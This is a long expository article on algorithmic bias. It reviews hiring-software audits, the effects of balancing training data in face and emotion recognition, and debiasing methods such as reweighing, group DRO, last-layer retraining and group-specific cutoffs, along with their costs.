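Records of real decisions show what happens to the people a system judges, which tests on chosen photographs do not. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each position, a model compared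 each applicant's play with that of at least 50 current employees and either recommended the applicant or did not.

American regulators look for adverse impact in a selection process by comparing each group's pass rate with the highest pass rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had also found no adverse impact in the pooled results.

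Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains that pooling results across jobs can hide racial differences, using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each job, such a tool might recommend 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 40 Black and 60 white applicants for the finance job. The ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate would be 1 across both jobs, but 0.67 for the finance job alone.

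When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. About 26% of applications from Black people went to positions with adverse impact against them. The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but the city's official example of the calculation appears to pool all positions.

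About 62% of the applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the study. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them underestimate the total, partly because they had to leave out positions with too few known applicants. Applicants who reported their race may also have differed from those who did not. The researchers also did not know which applicants would have done the job well. The differences are therefore enough to justify an investigation but do not prove illegal discrimination, and someone who accepts group differences when they are accurate would first want to see evidence of job performance.

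### Groups that nobody recorded

Counts of group shares, matched comparisons and edited photographs all require the auditor to name a group first, but the records often lack the labels needed to do this. *See the Emotion* (2026), which combines faces with recordings of brain activity, notes that its three datasets have no labels for race or culture and that no public dataset of this kind does. Software can guess people's race from their pictures, but even human labelers disagree about race. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label race and ethnicity in the same images, the labelers' agreement was only 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect.

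The choice of categories can also hide a problem. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five emotion models on photographs of children. The models scored 0.61 on average for white children, 0.60 for Black children and 0.53 for South Asian children, so an audit that compared only the first two groups would have missed the lower score for the third. This result is tentative because the test included only ten South Asian children.

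Some people who do badly under a system may not belong to any group that an auditor would think to name. In the hiring records, 10% of people who applied for four positions were recommended for none. The models rejected 42% of applications on average, so if their decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. The software stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them, so one way of playing could count against an applicant at several employers. The records don't show whether these applicants were suitable for the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues could identify them without knowing their race or gender because the records tracked each applicant across employers.

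## Does balancing the training data remove the bias?

If unrepresentative data cause a system's bias, a developer should be able to remove the bias by changing only the data. Researchers have tested this in facial expression recognition by training the same kind of network on many versions of one dataset that differ only in how often each group appears. In these experiments, skewed data reliably made a classifier biased, but some classifiers trained on balanced data were also biased.

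### Ways to balance a dataset

To stop group membership from helping to predict the label, a developer has to give every emotion the same mix of groups. The invented dataset with the 90/10 split has 450 happy white faces, 50 happy Black faces, 50 sad white faces and 450 sad Black faces. They could balance it by collecting another 400 happy Black faces and 400 sad white faces. This adds new information, but those faces may be hard to find.

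Resampling uses only the faces the developer already has. Undersampling keeps 50 faces of each kind and discards the other 800. Oversampling keeps every face and shows the network each of the 100 rarer ones nine times as often as the others, but the network may memorise those 100.

Reweighing keeps every face and changes how much each one counts in the loss. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe the standard version, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders devised:

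$$w = \frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group},\,\text{label})}$$

The numerator is the share of the dataset that a combination would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. A happy white face gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and a happy Black face gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. The 450 happy white faces then have a total weight of 250, as do the 50 happy Black faces. In the weighted data, a smiling Black face has an 80% chance of being labeled "happy" instead of 31%.

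However, the weights add no information. By a standard formula, an average over these 1,000 weighted faces is about as uncertain as an average over 360 equally weighted faces. A wrong label on one of the rare faces also counts five times.

Developers can also generate the missing faces. For *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on data from about 50,000 real faces and used it to produce equal numbers of people of each race, age group and gender. After filtering, they had about 15,000 invented people and 150,000 pictures. The generator had produced more lookalikes for groups that were rare in the real photographs, so those groups were less varied even though they were the same size as the others. Removing flawed pictures also upset the balance between age groups. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) compiled results in which face recognition models did best on white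 faces, whether they were trained on real or synthetic pictures.

### Removing the angry women

In 2022, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used FER+ to test the effect of a gender skew in training data. They balanced men and women within each emotion, then removed women or men from a single emotion in steps. They trained ten networks on each version, using about 9,500 images per network. The table shows how many of the angry faces in the test set the networks recognised.

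| Training data | Angry men recognised | Angry women recognised |
|---|---|---|
| As many angry women as angry men | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| No angry women | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| No angry men | 55.9% | 76.0% |

With balanced data, the gap was three percentage points, which was smaller than the variation between runs. It grew to 29 points when the training data included no angry women. Removing up to 20% of one gender's angry faces, or 40% of its happy ones, made no visible difference, and the researchers called this range a safe zone.

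*Less can be more* repeated the experiment on AffectNet, with training sets of about 117,000 images, and found that the gap in recognition between men and women grew roughly in line with the skew. Removing all the angry women produced a gap of 44 points, and removing all the angry men produced one of 47 points in the other direction. For neutral faces, the gap reached 76 points. In the anger experiment, most of the gap came from a drop in recognition of the missing gender, of up to 40 points, while recognition of the other gender rose by less than 10.

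Dominguez-Catena and colleagues suspect that the larger training sets made the networks more sensitive to small skews. This is plausible because a weak pattern is easier to learn from more examples. But in the 2022 experiment, the gender gap for anger varied by nearly five points between runs even with balanced data, which could have hidden a small effect. The difference matters in practice because the surplus of women among AffectNet's happy faces, for example, falls within the supposedly safe range.

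Removing a gender from every emotion at once did much less harm. Without any women in the training data, the average gap across emotions was 6 points, although it reached 24 for anger. Without any men, the average was 7.

### Biased Heritage

A later experiment added race and skewed two emotions at once. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, again started from AffectNet and estimated each person's gender and race with FairFace. Within each emotion, they cut every group down to the size of the smallest. They then drew training sets from this balanced pool in three ways:

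- To create representational bias, they changed the share of women, or of white people, by the same amount in every emotion.
- To create stereotypical bias in one emotion, they changed that share only among the happy faces.
- To create it in two emotions, they raised the share among the angry faces and lowered it among the sad ones, or the reverse.

Each series had 11 datasets, with the chosen group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. There were three series for gender and three for race, making 66 datasets. The researchers ran the whole process three times with new random samples, which gave 198 pairs of datasets and models.

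They measured the bias of each model in seven ways and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the bias of the training data. This correlation is 1 if the more biased dataset always produces the more biased model and 0 if the two are unrelated. For stereotypical bias, measured by Cramér's V, the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.70, with the highest for differences in how often the models predicted each emotion for each group. For representational bias, every correlation across the full set of experiments was weaker than 0.15.

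Representational bias also had an effect, but the stronger effect of stereotypical bias had obscured it. When the researchers looked only at the datasets with representational bias, its rank correlation with one measure of differences in recognition rates was 0.83. A rank correlation measures how consistently two things rise together, not how much they rise, and the bias scores rose less in these experiments than in the others.

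For gender, the effect was largest on most measures when both anger and sadness were skewed. For race, the scores were higher even with balanced data, and skewing the data changed them less. This may be partly because several measures take the largest difference between any two groups, which chance alone makes bigger with five groups than with two. The networks for race also had only about 15,000 training images each. Some bias scores doubled when all the happy faces were white but barely changed when none were, perhaps because the other four groups still shared the category.

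Skewed data also made the models less accurate, with error rates up to 5% higher when the gender imbalance was most extreme. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues conclude that fairness and accuracy may go together in facial expression recognition. However, the training sets for gender were all the same size, as were those for race, so the result does not show that discarding photographs to balance the data improves accuracy.

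### Why racial balance helped in one dataset and not another

*Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (Fan, Xiao and Washington, 2023) describes a similar test on two very different image collections. For CAFE, in which children posed each emotion and reported their own race, the researchers took five children from every racial group but one and varied the number in the remaining group from zero to ten. For AffectNet, they took either 50 or 3,500 faces from each of the other groups and varied the remaining group in the same proportions.

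On CAFE, balancing the training data raised the missing group's F1 score by an average of 27.2 points out of 100 as the group approached equal numbers. The F1 score combines the share of faces a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Prediction rates also became more equal between groups. A stricter measure based on error rates improved clearly only in the tests that varied the number of Latino children.

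On AffectNet, balance made almost no difference. With 3,500 faces per group, the F1 score stayed around 55 whatever share of the training data the tested group made up. The version with 50 faces per group, meant to check whether CAFE's small size explained its result, also showed no trend. But those networks scored only about 15, so they recognised expressions too poorly to test whether balance helps.

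Fan and colleagues suspect that biased annotators and wrong estimates of race hid any benefit on AffectNet, but the kind of bias they varied may matter more. They sampled faces by race alone, which changes representational bias but keeps any link between race and emotion. *Biased Heritage* found that representational bias has little effect on models trained on AffectNet. A network can probably learn most of what it needs to recognise a smile from 21,000 faces from six other groups, whereas 20 posing children may be too few. Anger was the one emotion that Fan's networks recognised better with extra East Asian faces, and this exception fits the explanation. In the counts by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, East Asian people make up 5.8% of AffectNet's training faces but only 2.7% of the angry ones.

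Part of the gain on CAFE may also come from having more training data. The researchers added children from the missing group without removing any others, so the balanced training set had 25 children instead of 20.

### Older faces

Age is a harder test, because older faces are rare in AffectNet and also look different. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues found in *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) that networks often mistook neutral older faces for angry or sad ones, probably because of wrinkles and folds. They used software to estimate the ages of the people in AffectNet, then grouped the faces by age range and emotion. They gave each face a weight equal to the size of the smallest group divided by the size of its own group. In the 90/10 example, this gives weights of 0.11 and 1, the same nine-to-one ratio as reweighing.

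The table shows average F1 scores on laboratory photographs before and after weighting by age. Both versions already gave more weight to rare emotions.

| Network | Children | Adults under 60 | People 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.781 → 0.770 | 0.845 → 0.852 | 0.753 → 0.814 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.744 → 0.759 | 0.826 → 0.842 | 0.754 → 0.804 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.778 → 0.757 | 0.831 → 0.804 | 0.733 → 0.762 |

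All three networks improved on older faces. In ConvNeXt, the gap between younger adults and older people shrank from 0.092 to 0.038. Results for the other age groups depended on the network. ConvNeXt got worse on children, but by less than the variation between runs, and Swin Transformer improved on all three age groups. MobileNetV3, which has about a sixteenth as many parameters as the other two, got worse on children and younger adults, and its average over the three groups fell slightly. This fits Hooker's argument that a small model has less capacity for rare cases.

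Weighting did not help with children's fearful faces, which the networks confused with surprised ones. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that children may express the two emotions less distinctly. If a face does not show the difference, changing the weights cannot help a network detect it. The results for older people may not hold elsewhere, because they come from a single collection that has no photographs of surprise and only 114 of each emotion it includes.

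### Equal numbers and unequal errors in face recognition

Face recognition has much larger balanced datasets. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues trained a standard network on 1.3 million photographs balanced between four ethnic groups, and another on a larger, unbalanced set. They tested both networks on two balanced collections, RFW and BFW. The table shows how unequal the groups' error rates were, on a scale where 0 means equal.

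| Type of error and test | Balanced training set | Larger, unbalanced training set |
|---|---|---|
| Matching two different people, RFW | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Matching two different people, BFW | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Missing a true match, RFW | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Missing a true match, BFW | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on balanced data made false match rates more equal across groups in one of the two tests, but it made missed match rates less equal in both. The two training sets also differ in size, so balance may not explain every difference in the results. Error rates still differed between groups after training on equal numbers from each group.

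Linghu and colleagues explain this by how such systems make decisions. The network gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the developer sets a threshold so high that very few pairs of different people exceed it. False matches therefore depend on the extreme scores, while balancing mostly affects the average. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with the same average in two groups, but with a spread 10% wider in the second. A threshold set four of the first group's standard deviations above the average lets through about 3 in 100,000 of that group's pairs, but about 14 in 100,000 of the second group's.

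### The conditions for success

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when balancing the data by group and label is enough to remove bias. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell small digits from large ones in pictures with a band of red or blue noise. In the skewed training set, the colour usually predicted the answer. On pictures where colour did not predict the answer, these networks were right 72% of the time overall, but only 38% for the worst combination of colour and digit. Training on balanced data raised these figures to 88% and 84%.

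Balancing worked because the colour had nothing to do with the digit's shape and the researchers knew the colour of every picture. When they added a green cross whose position was also linked to the answer, but balanced only the colour, accuracy was 65% overall and 56% for the worst combination. A developer who balances a dataset by gender can likewise leave it skewed by age or hairstyle.

Balancing also failed when the digit helped determine the colour. Wrinkles could cause the same problem in faces. Suppose a crease between the brows appears on every angry face and on every older face. In a dataset with equal numbers of angry and calm people of each age, a rule that calls every creased face angry is right 75% of the time but wrong about every calm older person. In Schrouff's version of this problem, accuracy for the worst combination was 0%. To do better, a network has to find some other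 sign of anger, and balancing the data doesn't guarantee that it will.

Balancing the data helped only partly with photographs of celebrities, in which about half of the women but only 7% of the men had blond hair. When Schrouff and colleagues balanced the data, a network's accuracy at detecting blond hair in the group it did worst on rose from 31% to 67%, still well below its overall accuracy of 84%. They suspect that another feature, which they had not balanced, was also linked to hair colour.

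Balancing the data can leave the bias in place if the labels are wrong. Suppose that 30 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women in a dataset are frowning, and that annotators label 60% of the frowning men angry but only 40% of the frowning women. Each gender then has 18 angry faces, so the dataset looks balanced and reweighing gives every face a weight of 1. A network trained on these labels still learns to rate a frowning man as more likely to be angry than a frowning woman. Fixing this requires changing the labels or comparing faces with the same muscle movements, as Chen and Joo did.

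Balancing training data by group can be too crude. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) reports that face recognition was fairer when developers balanced the data along a continuous scale instead of by separate ethnic groups.

### What balancing costs

Undersampling can discard most of a dataset. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues removed only 17% of AffectNet's training images to balance it by gender within each emotion, but 74% to balance it by race, which left 74,550 of 282,853 images and just 8% of the white faces. They also had to leave out Indian and Southeast Asian people because there were too few of them. Keeping all seven groups would have shrunk the balanced set to 28,028 images, because Southeast Asian people are the smallest group in every emotion, with only 4,004 faces in all. Just 48 of those faces are labelled disgusted, and splitting them by gender and three age groups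 would leave an average of eight in each subgroup.

Reweighing keeps all the images, but it can worsen results for the people it is meant to help. Ionescu and colleagues simulated a medical condition that affected 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of the majority, with every case correctly recorded. Without reweighing, the model missed 30.7% of the cases in the minority group. With it, the model missed 36.8%, or 82 more cases for every 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases shrank, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the harm to the minority group.

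This happens because reweighing makes the condition look equally common in both groups. It pulls each group's predictions towards the overall rate, which is close to the majority's rate, so the minority's predictions change more. If a small group really were angry more often in a set of photographs, reweighing would also make a network miss more of that group's angry faces.

The same adjustment can correct a bias if the recorded difference between groups is false. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may under-record in minority groups because they screen those patients less often. The condition then looks rarer in these groups than it is, and reweighing raises the predicted risk for patients in them.

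## Does changing the training or the outputs remove bias or hide it?

If a developer can't balance the data, or balancing it still leaves a gap, they can change what the network learns from the same examples or how its scores become decisions. One such method is Chen and Joo's penalty, which compares faces with the same muscle movements (action units). The better-known methods don't need action units, but nearly all of them need group labels at some stage. Some also make the error rates more equal without making the system better for anyone.

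### Hiding the group from the network

If nothing in a network's internal features, the list of numbers from which it scores the categories, revealed a person's group, the answer could not depend on the group either. Adversarial training tries to achieve this with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the group from the list. The main network learns to do its own task and, at the same time, to make the adversary fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe objectives of this form:

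$$\min_{adv}\; L(adv(h(x)), z) \qquad\qquad \min_{h,\,c}\; L(c(h(x)), y) - \lambda\, L(adv(h(x)), z)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of features for example $x$, $c$ is the part of the network that turns the list into an answer, $y$ is the label and $z$ is the group. The minus sign rewards the main network for raising the adversary's loss, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Suppose there are two equally common groups and the adversary gives the right one a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. If the features no longer carry any information about the group, the adversary can do no better than chance, and its loss rises to 0.69. With $\lambda$ at 1, training would favor this change as long as it raised the main network's own loss by less than 0.58. The adversary needs a group label for each training example, but the finished system can be used without knowing anyone's group.

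Elazar and Goldberg tested the method on tweets. The main network predicted whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the group was the author's race, estimated from location and wording. Although the data were perfectly balanced by race and label, a classifier trained on an ordinary network's features identified race correctly 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

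Adversarial training left some information about race in the network's features, even though the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance. Elazar and Goldberg froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on its features. The classifier identified race 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The network had been trained against a single adversary that was changing alongside it, and a new classifier could still find what that adversary had missed. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped, but none reliably removed race, gender and age.

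They also examined DeepMoji, a network that learned to represent emotion by predicting emojis in 1.2 billion tweets. Its features revealed the race of a tweet's author 84.7% of the time. A developer who built an emotion classifier on these features would therefore also be giving it a good deal of information about race.

### Gender in "debiased" words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar problem in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. A program derives them from large amounts of text, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Earlier researchers had measured the gender bias of a word $w$ by how far its list leans towards "he" and away from "she":

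$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec{w}\cdot(\vec{he} - \vec{she})$$

One debiasing method removes the gender component from every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". Another trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single number, which the developer can then leave out.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity, without gender labels. In the original embeddings, the clusters matched the words' gender leanings almost perfectly. After debiasing, they still matched for 92.5% of the words with the first method and 85.6% with the second. Removing one component hardly changes the distances between words. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

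The bias measure therefore fell sharply, but most of the pattern behind it remained. A program that sorted CVs could learn from biased hiring records to mark down CVs containing words from one cluster, even if its embeddings scored low on that measure. But Gonen and Goldberg did not build such a program, so they did not show that debiased embeddings lead to biased decisions.

Testing the most extreme words may also exaggerate the problem. Words such as "breastfeeding" and "bra" differ from "training camp" and "journeyman" in topic as well as gender, so any useful embedding would keep them apart. Professions are a fairer test, and the evidence there is still strong. The correlation between a profession's original gender leaning and the number of male-leaning words near it fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 with the first method, and from 0.82 to 0.79 with the second.

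### Training for the group with the highest loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, makes no attempt to hide the group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group $g$ currently has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) defined a group as a combination of an attribute and a label, such as men with blond hair. The network's parameters are $\theta$, and $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. Their method requires knowing the group of every training example.

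In simplified form, group DRO gives each group a weight, multiplies it by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$ at each training step, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.3 and 0.9. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, the weights become 0.35 and 0.65, so the second group has more influence on the next change to the parameters. Reweighing sets the weights in advance from group sizes, whereas group DRO updates them from the losses, so even a common group can gain weight if its loss is relatively high.

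Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the training data. Once the network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in all groups, so no group stands out as the worst. They tested this by training networks to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training images of every group, but only 41.1% on the test images of the worst-served group. When the researchers stopped both kinds of training early, accuracy on the worst-served group was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training.

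### Replacing only the last layer

A network may learn the features it needs and still give them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds. They trained a network on a version with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. When the backgrounds were mixed, the network got 38.4% right in the worst-performing group. It got 94% right when the same kinds of birds were on plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds but was relying on the background.

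Their remedy has three steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data, without group labels.
2. Throw away the last layer, which turns the features into scores, and keep everything before it fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which every group is equally common.

Suppose a photo shows a waterbird on land, and the feature for the bird is +1 while the feature for the background is −1. If the last layer weights them by 0.4 and 0.6, the score is −0.2 and the answer is "landbird". If a new last layer weights them by 0.9 and 0.1, the score is +0.8 and the answer is "waterbird". The background is still in the features, but it no longer decides the answer. A test like Gonen and Goldberg's would therefore find plenty of leftover information, even though the system now makes far fewer mistakes.

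Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned well. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' test with digits joined to cars and trucks. When the digit predicted the answer perfectly in training, a new last layer could not reliably tell the cars from the trucks. Sometimes the network has the feature in its earlier layers but loses it before the last one. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained the classifier on features from all the layers, which improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on several standard tests.

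Kirichenko and colleagues compiled these main results as of 2022. The table also includes Just Train Twice, which doesn't need group labels for the training examples. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
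| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

The gains for the worst group are large, but so few people belong to it that the total number of errors rises. Among 1,000 CelebA photographs with the same mix of groups as the training data, about nine show blond men. Retraining the last layer corrects the answer for about four of them but increases total errors by 40. This may still be worthwhile if the system will be used where blond men are more common, or if mistakes about them are especially harmful.

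### A different cutoff for each group

A developer can also leave the trained network alone and change how its scores become answers. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed choosing a separate score cutoff for each group. Under their "equal opportunity" criterion, the system finds the same share of the people who have the property it is looking for in every group.

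In this invented example, a system gives each face a happiness score between 0 and 1. Each group has 100 happy faces and 100 faces that are not happy.

| | Group A, cutoff 0.5 | Group B, cutoff 0.5 | Group B, cutoff 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy faces labelled happy | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Other faces labelled happy | 20 | 10 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% | 72.5% |

With a cutoff of 0.5 for everyone, the system misses twice as many happy people in group B as in group A. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 for group B alone closes that gap but adds 25 false positives.

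Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter condition, equalised odds, which requires equal false positive rates as well. Here that would mean raising group A's rate from 20% to 35%. To do this, the developer could pick a quarter of group A's faces at random, ignore their scores, and label a random 80% of them happy. Group A's accuracy would then fall to 72.5%, and group B's results would not change. Hardt and colleagues' method also often has to make some decisions at random, usually for people whose scores lie between two cutoffs.

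They applied these rules to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for an imaginary lender that profits from applicants with at least an 82% chance of repaying. One cutoff for everybody earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, but Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white ones. Equal opportunity earned 92.8% and equalised odds 80.2%. Approving the same share of every racial group earned 69.8%.

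Group cutoffs need no retraining, only a sample with scores, outcomes and groups. But the system has to know each person's group at the moment of decision, which the other methods avoid:

| Method | Who needs a group label during development | Group needed for each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Examples that train the adversary | No |
| Group DRO | All training examples | No |
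| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | No |
| Separate cutoffs | A sample for choosing the cutoffs | Yes |

Setting different cutoffs for different groups can be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a hiring model's score may count as such a test. A lender that set a cutoff for each race would risk breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rules depend on the use, however, and Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

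Applying a different cutoff to each group is harder with faces, because the system would usually have to guess a person's group from the photograph. With the gender classifier that Chen and Joo used, it would apply the wrong cutoff to about one person in 18.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that statistics alone can't show whether such a correction removes a use of race or introduces one. Suppose one lender's score uses a stand-in for race, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, and another's uses only income, which differs between racial groups and directly affects repayment. Hardt and colleagues constructed versions of these two cases in which scores, repayments and groups have the same joint distribution. Adjusting the score by group would cancel the use of race in the first case and add one in the second. An auditor has to know what goes into the score to tell the cases apart.

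### When nobody knows the groups

Image collections seldom include group labels, so methods that work without them would be the most useful for faces. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second that gives more weight to the training examples the first got wrong. This works if those examples mostly show people who break the pattern, such as blond men. On AffectNet, where annotators often disagreed, many of them would probably have doubtful labels, and the second network would concentrate on those. Just Train Twice also needs group labels on a validation set, which developers use to choose its settings.

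Newer comparisons still depend on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) introduces SCER, a method that had the highest worst-group accuracy on four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. However, the paper's main comparison covers only methods that use group labels throughout training and validation. It also selects the best version of each method by worst-group accuracy, which a developer without group labels couldn't do.

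*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually did better than last-layer retraining, probably because group DRO can change all the parameters. Two newer methods usually gained more than either. RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to a known shortcut, and CFKD trains it on generated images that break the shortcut. The study also tested group labels inferred by SpRAy, a program that looks for clusters in the parts of an image that a network relies on. On one dataset these labels worked about as well as the true ones, but SpRAy had inferred the groups there almost perfectly. It may easily find a shortcut such as a metal token on an X-ray, but age and gender may be harder to find because they affect the whole face.

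Even with good labels, the groups become too small as the number of attributes grows. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that last-layer retraining works poorly with several shortcuts at once, because each one divides the data further. A face dataset with seven expressions, two genders, five races and three age ranges has 210 combinations. If the rarest has only eight images, a fully balanced set contains 1,680 images, and just eight represent everyone in each combination.

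### Equality by making some people worse off

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-served group gains or because the better-served group loses. Philosophers call the second case levelling down. The version of adversarial training in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) comes close to it. The adversary receives the network's answer and the true label instead of the internal features, so the answer helps it predict a person's group only if answers differ between groups among people with the same label. The researchers used the method to predict from census data who earned more than $50,000 a year.

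| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Others classified as high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

Both gaps nearly disappeared, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the new model correctly identified only two more of the women who earned over $50,000, and missed 222 more of the men who did. It also wrongly classified 193 more women as high earners. The model had not become better at predicting women's incomes, although some of the misclassified women might benefit if a bank used the predictions to offer loans.

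The results can be even worse on photographs. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested fairness methods on CelebA, including oversampling, an adversarial method, and two of the methods Chen and Joo had compared. Every existing method lowered accuracy, averaged over 13 attributes, for both men and women, and the gaps shrank because the group with higher accuracy lost more of it.

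Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the same memorisation that made group DRO fail. A large network gets nearly every training example right, so its training error is about zero for every group, and a penalty for unequal training errors has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images. A method can still reduce that gap by making the network worse at the task, since a classifier that guesses at random has the same error rates for every group.

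They therefore recommend judging a method by its accuracy on the worst-served group. Their own method generates new faces by blending the features of similar real ones. In a test with 10,000 training images, it raised accuracy for the worse-served gender from 85.7% to 85.9% and also raised overall accuracy. Yet the gap, usually measured as the difference in true positive rates, widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the more accurate system.

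Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down is a predictable result of demanding equality and then maximising accuracy. Closing the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy means changing the system's least certain answers in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. They found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits.

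Mittelstadt and colleagues use cancer screening to show the harm of equalizing rates by lowering the higher one. Suppose a system finds 80% of future cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients. The developer lowers the cutoff for Black patients until the system finds 70%, and going further would cause too many false alarms. Raising the cutoff for white patients would make the rates equal, but the system would miss another 100 cancers among every 1,000 white patients who will develop the disease, and no Black patient would be better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates, such as finding at least 70% of cancers in every group, with no requirement to lower a rate that is already higher.

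Hardt and colleagues had earlier defended strict equality. If a lender must predict equally well for every group, its profits depend on the group it predicts worst, so it has a reason to collect better information about that group. The argument is reasonable for loans, because the lender loses money on its poor predictions until it improves them. It is much weaker for cancer screening, where poor predictions harm the patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection also has limits, since it concerns losses that help nobody. If a hospital can scan only 100 people, giving some of the places to Black patients whom the system had overlooked takes places from others, but those Black patients benefit.

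### When the data change

All these methods learn their corrections from a particular set of examples, and most tests use new images from the same source. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested a small change, keeping the groups the same but altering the mix of examples within the smallest group, such as by using different bird species in Waterbirds. Most existing methods then did noticeably worse on the worst-performing group. On CelebA, the accuracy of PDE, one of the best methods on the original test, fell by about 34.7%. The paper's own method held up better. Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that the examples within each group stay much the same.

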